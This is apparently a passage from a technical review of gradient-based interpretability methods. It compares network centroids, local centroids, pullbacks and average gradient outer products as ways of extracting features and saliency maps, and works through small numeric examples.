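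A network centroid is the gradient of the summed logits. The local centroid averages this gradient over a neighbourhood, so it is SmoothGrad applied to the summed logits, as Walker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The average mixes the centroids of all the regions the neighbourhood overlaps. In the three-unit network with output weights (1, 1, −2), the centroid at (0.45, 0.45) is (1, 1). About 9 per cent of the disc of radius 0.1 around that point lies beyond unit 3's boundary, where the centroid is (−1, −1), so the local centroid is about (0.82, 0.82).

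Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that several popular saliency methods produce nearly the same map for a trained network as for an untrained one, so those maps cannot explain what the network learned. Walker and colleagues report that the local centroids of randomly initialised networks are uninformative, so their maps do depend on training. This does not establish whether the highlighted pixels are the ones that decide the class.

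One reason to doubt centroids for softmax classifiers is that they are gradients of the sum of the logits, which does not affect the class probabilities. Other gradient-based maps can avoid this problem by using the loss or the probabilities instead of the logits. The shift that Srinivas and Fleuret describe changes the gradients of the logits but not those of the loss, and *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* reports that heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed the same when the manipulated network's other heatmaps changed. Switching to probabilities does not work for the centroid, because they always add up to 1 and the gradient of their sum is therefore zero at every input.

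A map built from the summed logits is also the same for every class. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) starts from similar geometry but computes a map for one class at a time. It treats the network at a given input as an affine function and uses the transposed linear part to carry a chosen output direction back to the pixels. The result is called a pullback, and for ReLU networks it is the ordinary gradient. Choosing the all-ones direction would give the network centroid, but the paper chooses the direction of a single class.

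A ReLU unit whose value is slightly below zero contributes nothing to the gradient, although it would at many neighbouring inputs. Satkiewicz and colleagues refine the gradient by replacing the unit's on/off state, in the backward pass only, with the probability that the unit would be on if its value varied randomly around the current one. At (0.45, 0.45), unit 3 of the example has the value −0.1. If the value varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the unit would be on with probability 0.16, and the softened gradient would be (1 − 2 × 0.16)·(1,1) = (0.68, 0.68). A single backward pass thus approximates an average over neighbouring regions.

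For smooth networks, their pullback differs from the gradient even without this softening, because it leaves out the change in a unit's gate. For a SiLU unit with weights w, the pullback is s(u)·w, which is the average of the unit's "on" and "off" sites in Balestriero and Baraniuk's probabilistic account. The gradient has an additional term for the gate's change. In that respect, the pullback extends the idea of a centroid to smooth networks more faithfully than the row sum does.

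Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced the gradient with the pullback in four existing explanation methods, then tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three architectures using five measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. The pullback scored better in 46 of the 60 comparisons. Walker and colleagues support the local centroid with pictures, so it is unknown how it would rank on these measures. All the evidence for centroids as features comes from Walker's group, and there appears to be no independent replication.

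### Features from gradient outer products

Another line of research already extracts features from gradients, but it summarizes the Jacobian differently. The average gradient outer product is the mean of JᵀJ over a dataset, a matrix with one row and one column per input coordinate. Its leading eigenvectors are the input directions to which the outputs are most sensitive. According to *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that this matrix correlates strongly with the covariance of a network's weights throughout training. They used this finding to build recursive feature machines, the kernel methods described earlier.

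The outer product keeps information that the row sum loses. The identity map and the map that returns (x₁ + x₂, 0), compared earlier, have the same centroid. But JᵀJ for the identity map is the identity matrix, which weights both input directions equally, while JᵀJ for the other map is the all-ones matrix, which is sensitive only to the direction (1,1).

It also has a firmer theoretical basis. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) considers functions that depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. The first round of kernel regression captures mainly the simplest part of such a function, but the outer product of its gradients identifies the relevant directions, and the next round amplifies them. No comparable theorem guarantees that lines of centroids recover the features of a known function. It is also further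 along in practical use. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) cites three studies from 2026 that apply recursive feature machines to monitoring and steering AI models.

Centroids have an advantage over the outer product when different inputs depend on different features. The outer product is averaged over the dataset, so for a star whose edges face equally in all directions it is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which doesn't reveal the directions of the edges. The centroids keep one vector per input and separate into lines.

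Much of this difference comes from the averaging and the all-ones vector, and one can change either. If v is a random vector of independent signs with one entry per output, computing Jᵀv takes one backward pass, as computing a centroid does, and the average of (Jᵀv)(Jᵀv)ᵀ over many such vectors approximates JᵀJ. A few random vectors per input would therefore preserve information that cancels in the row sum, while still describing each input separately. Walker and colleagues compare centroids only with activations in their probe and dictionary experiments, so it remains unknown whether the all-ones vector works better than a random one.
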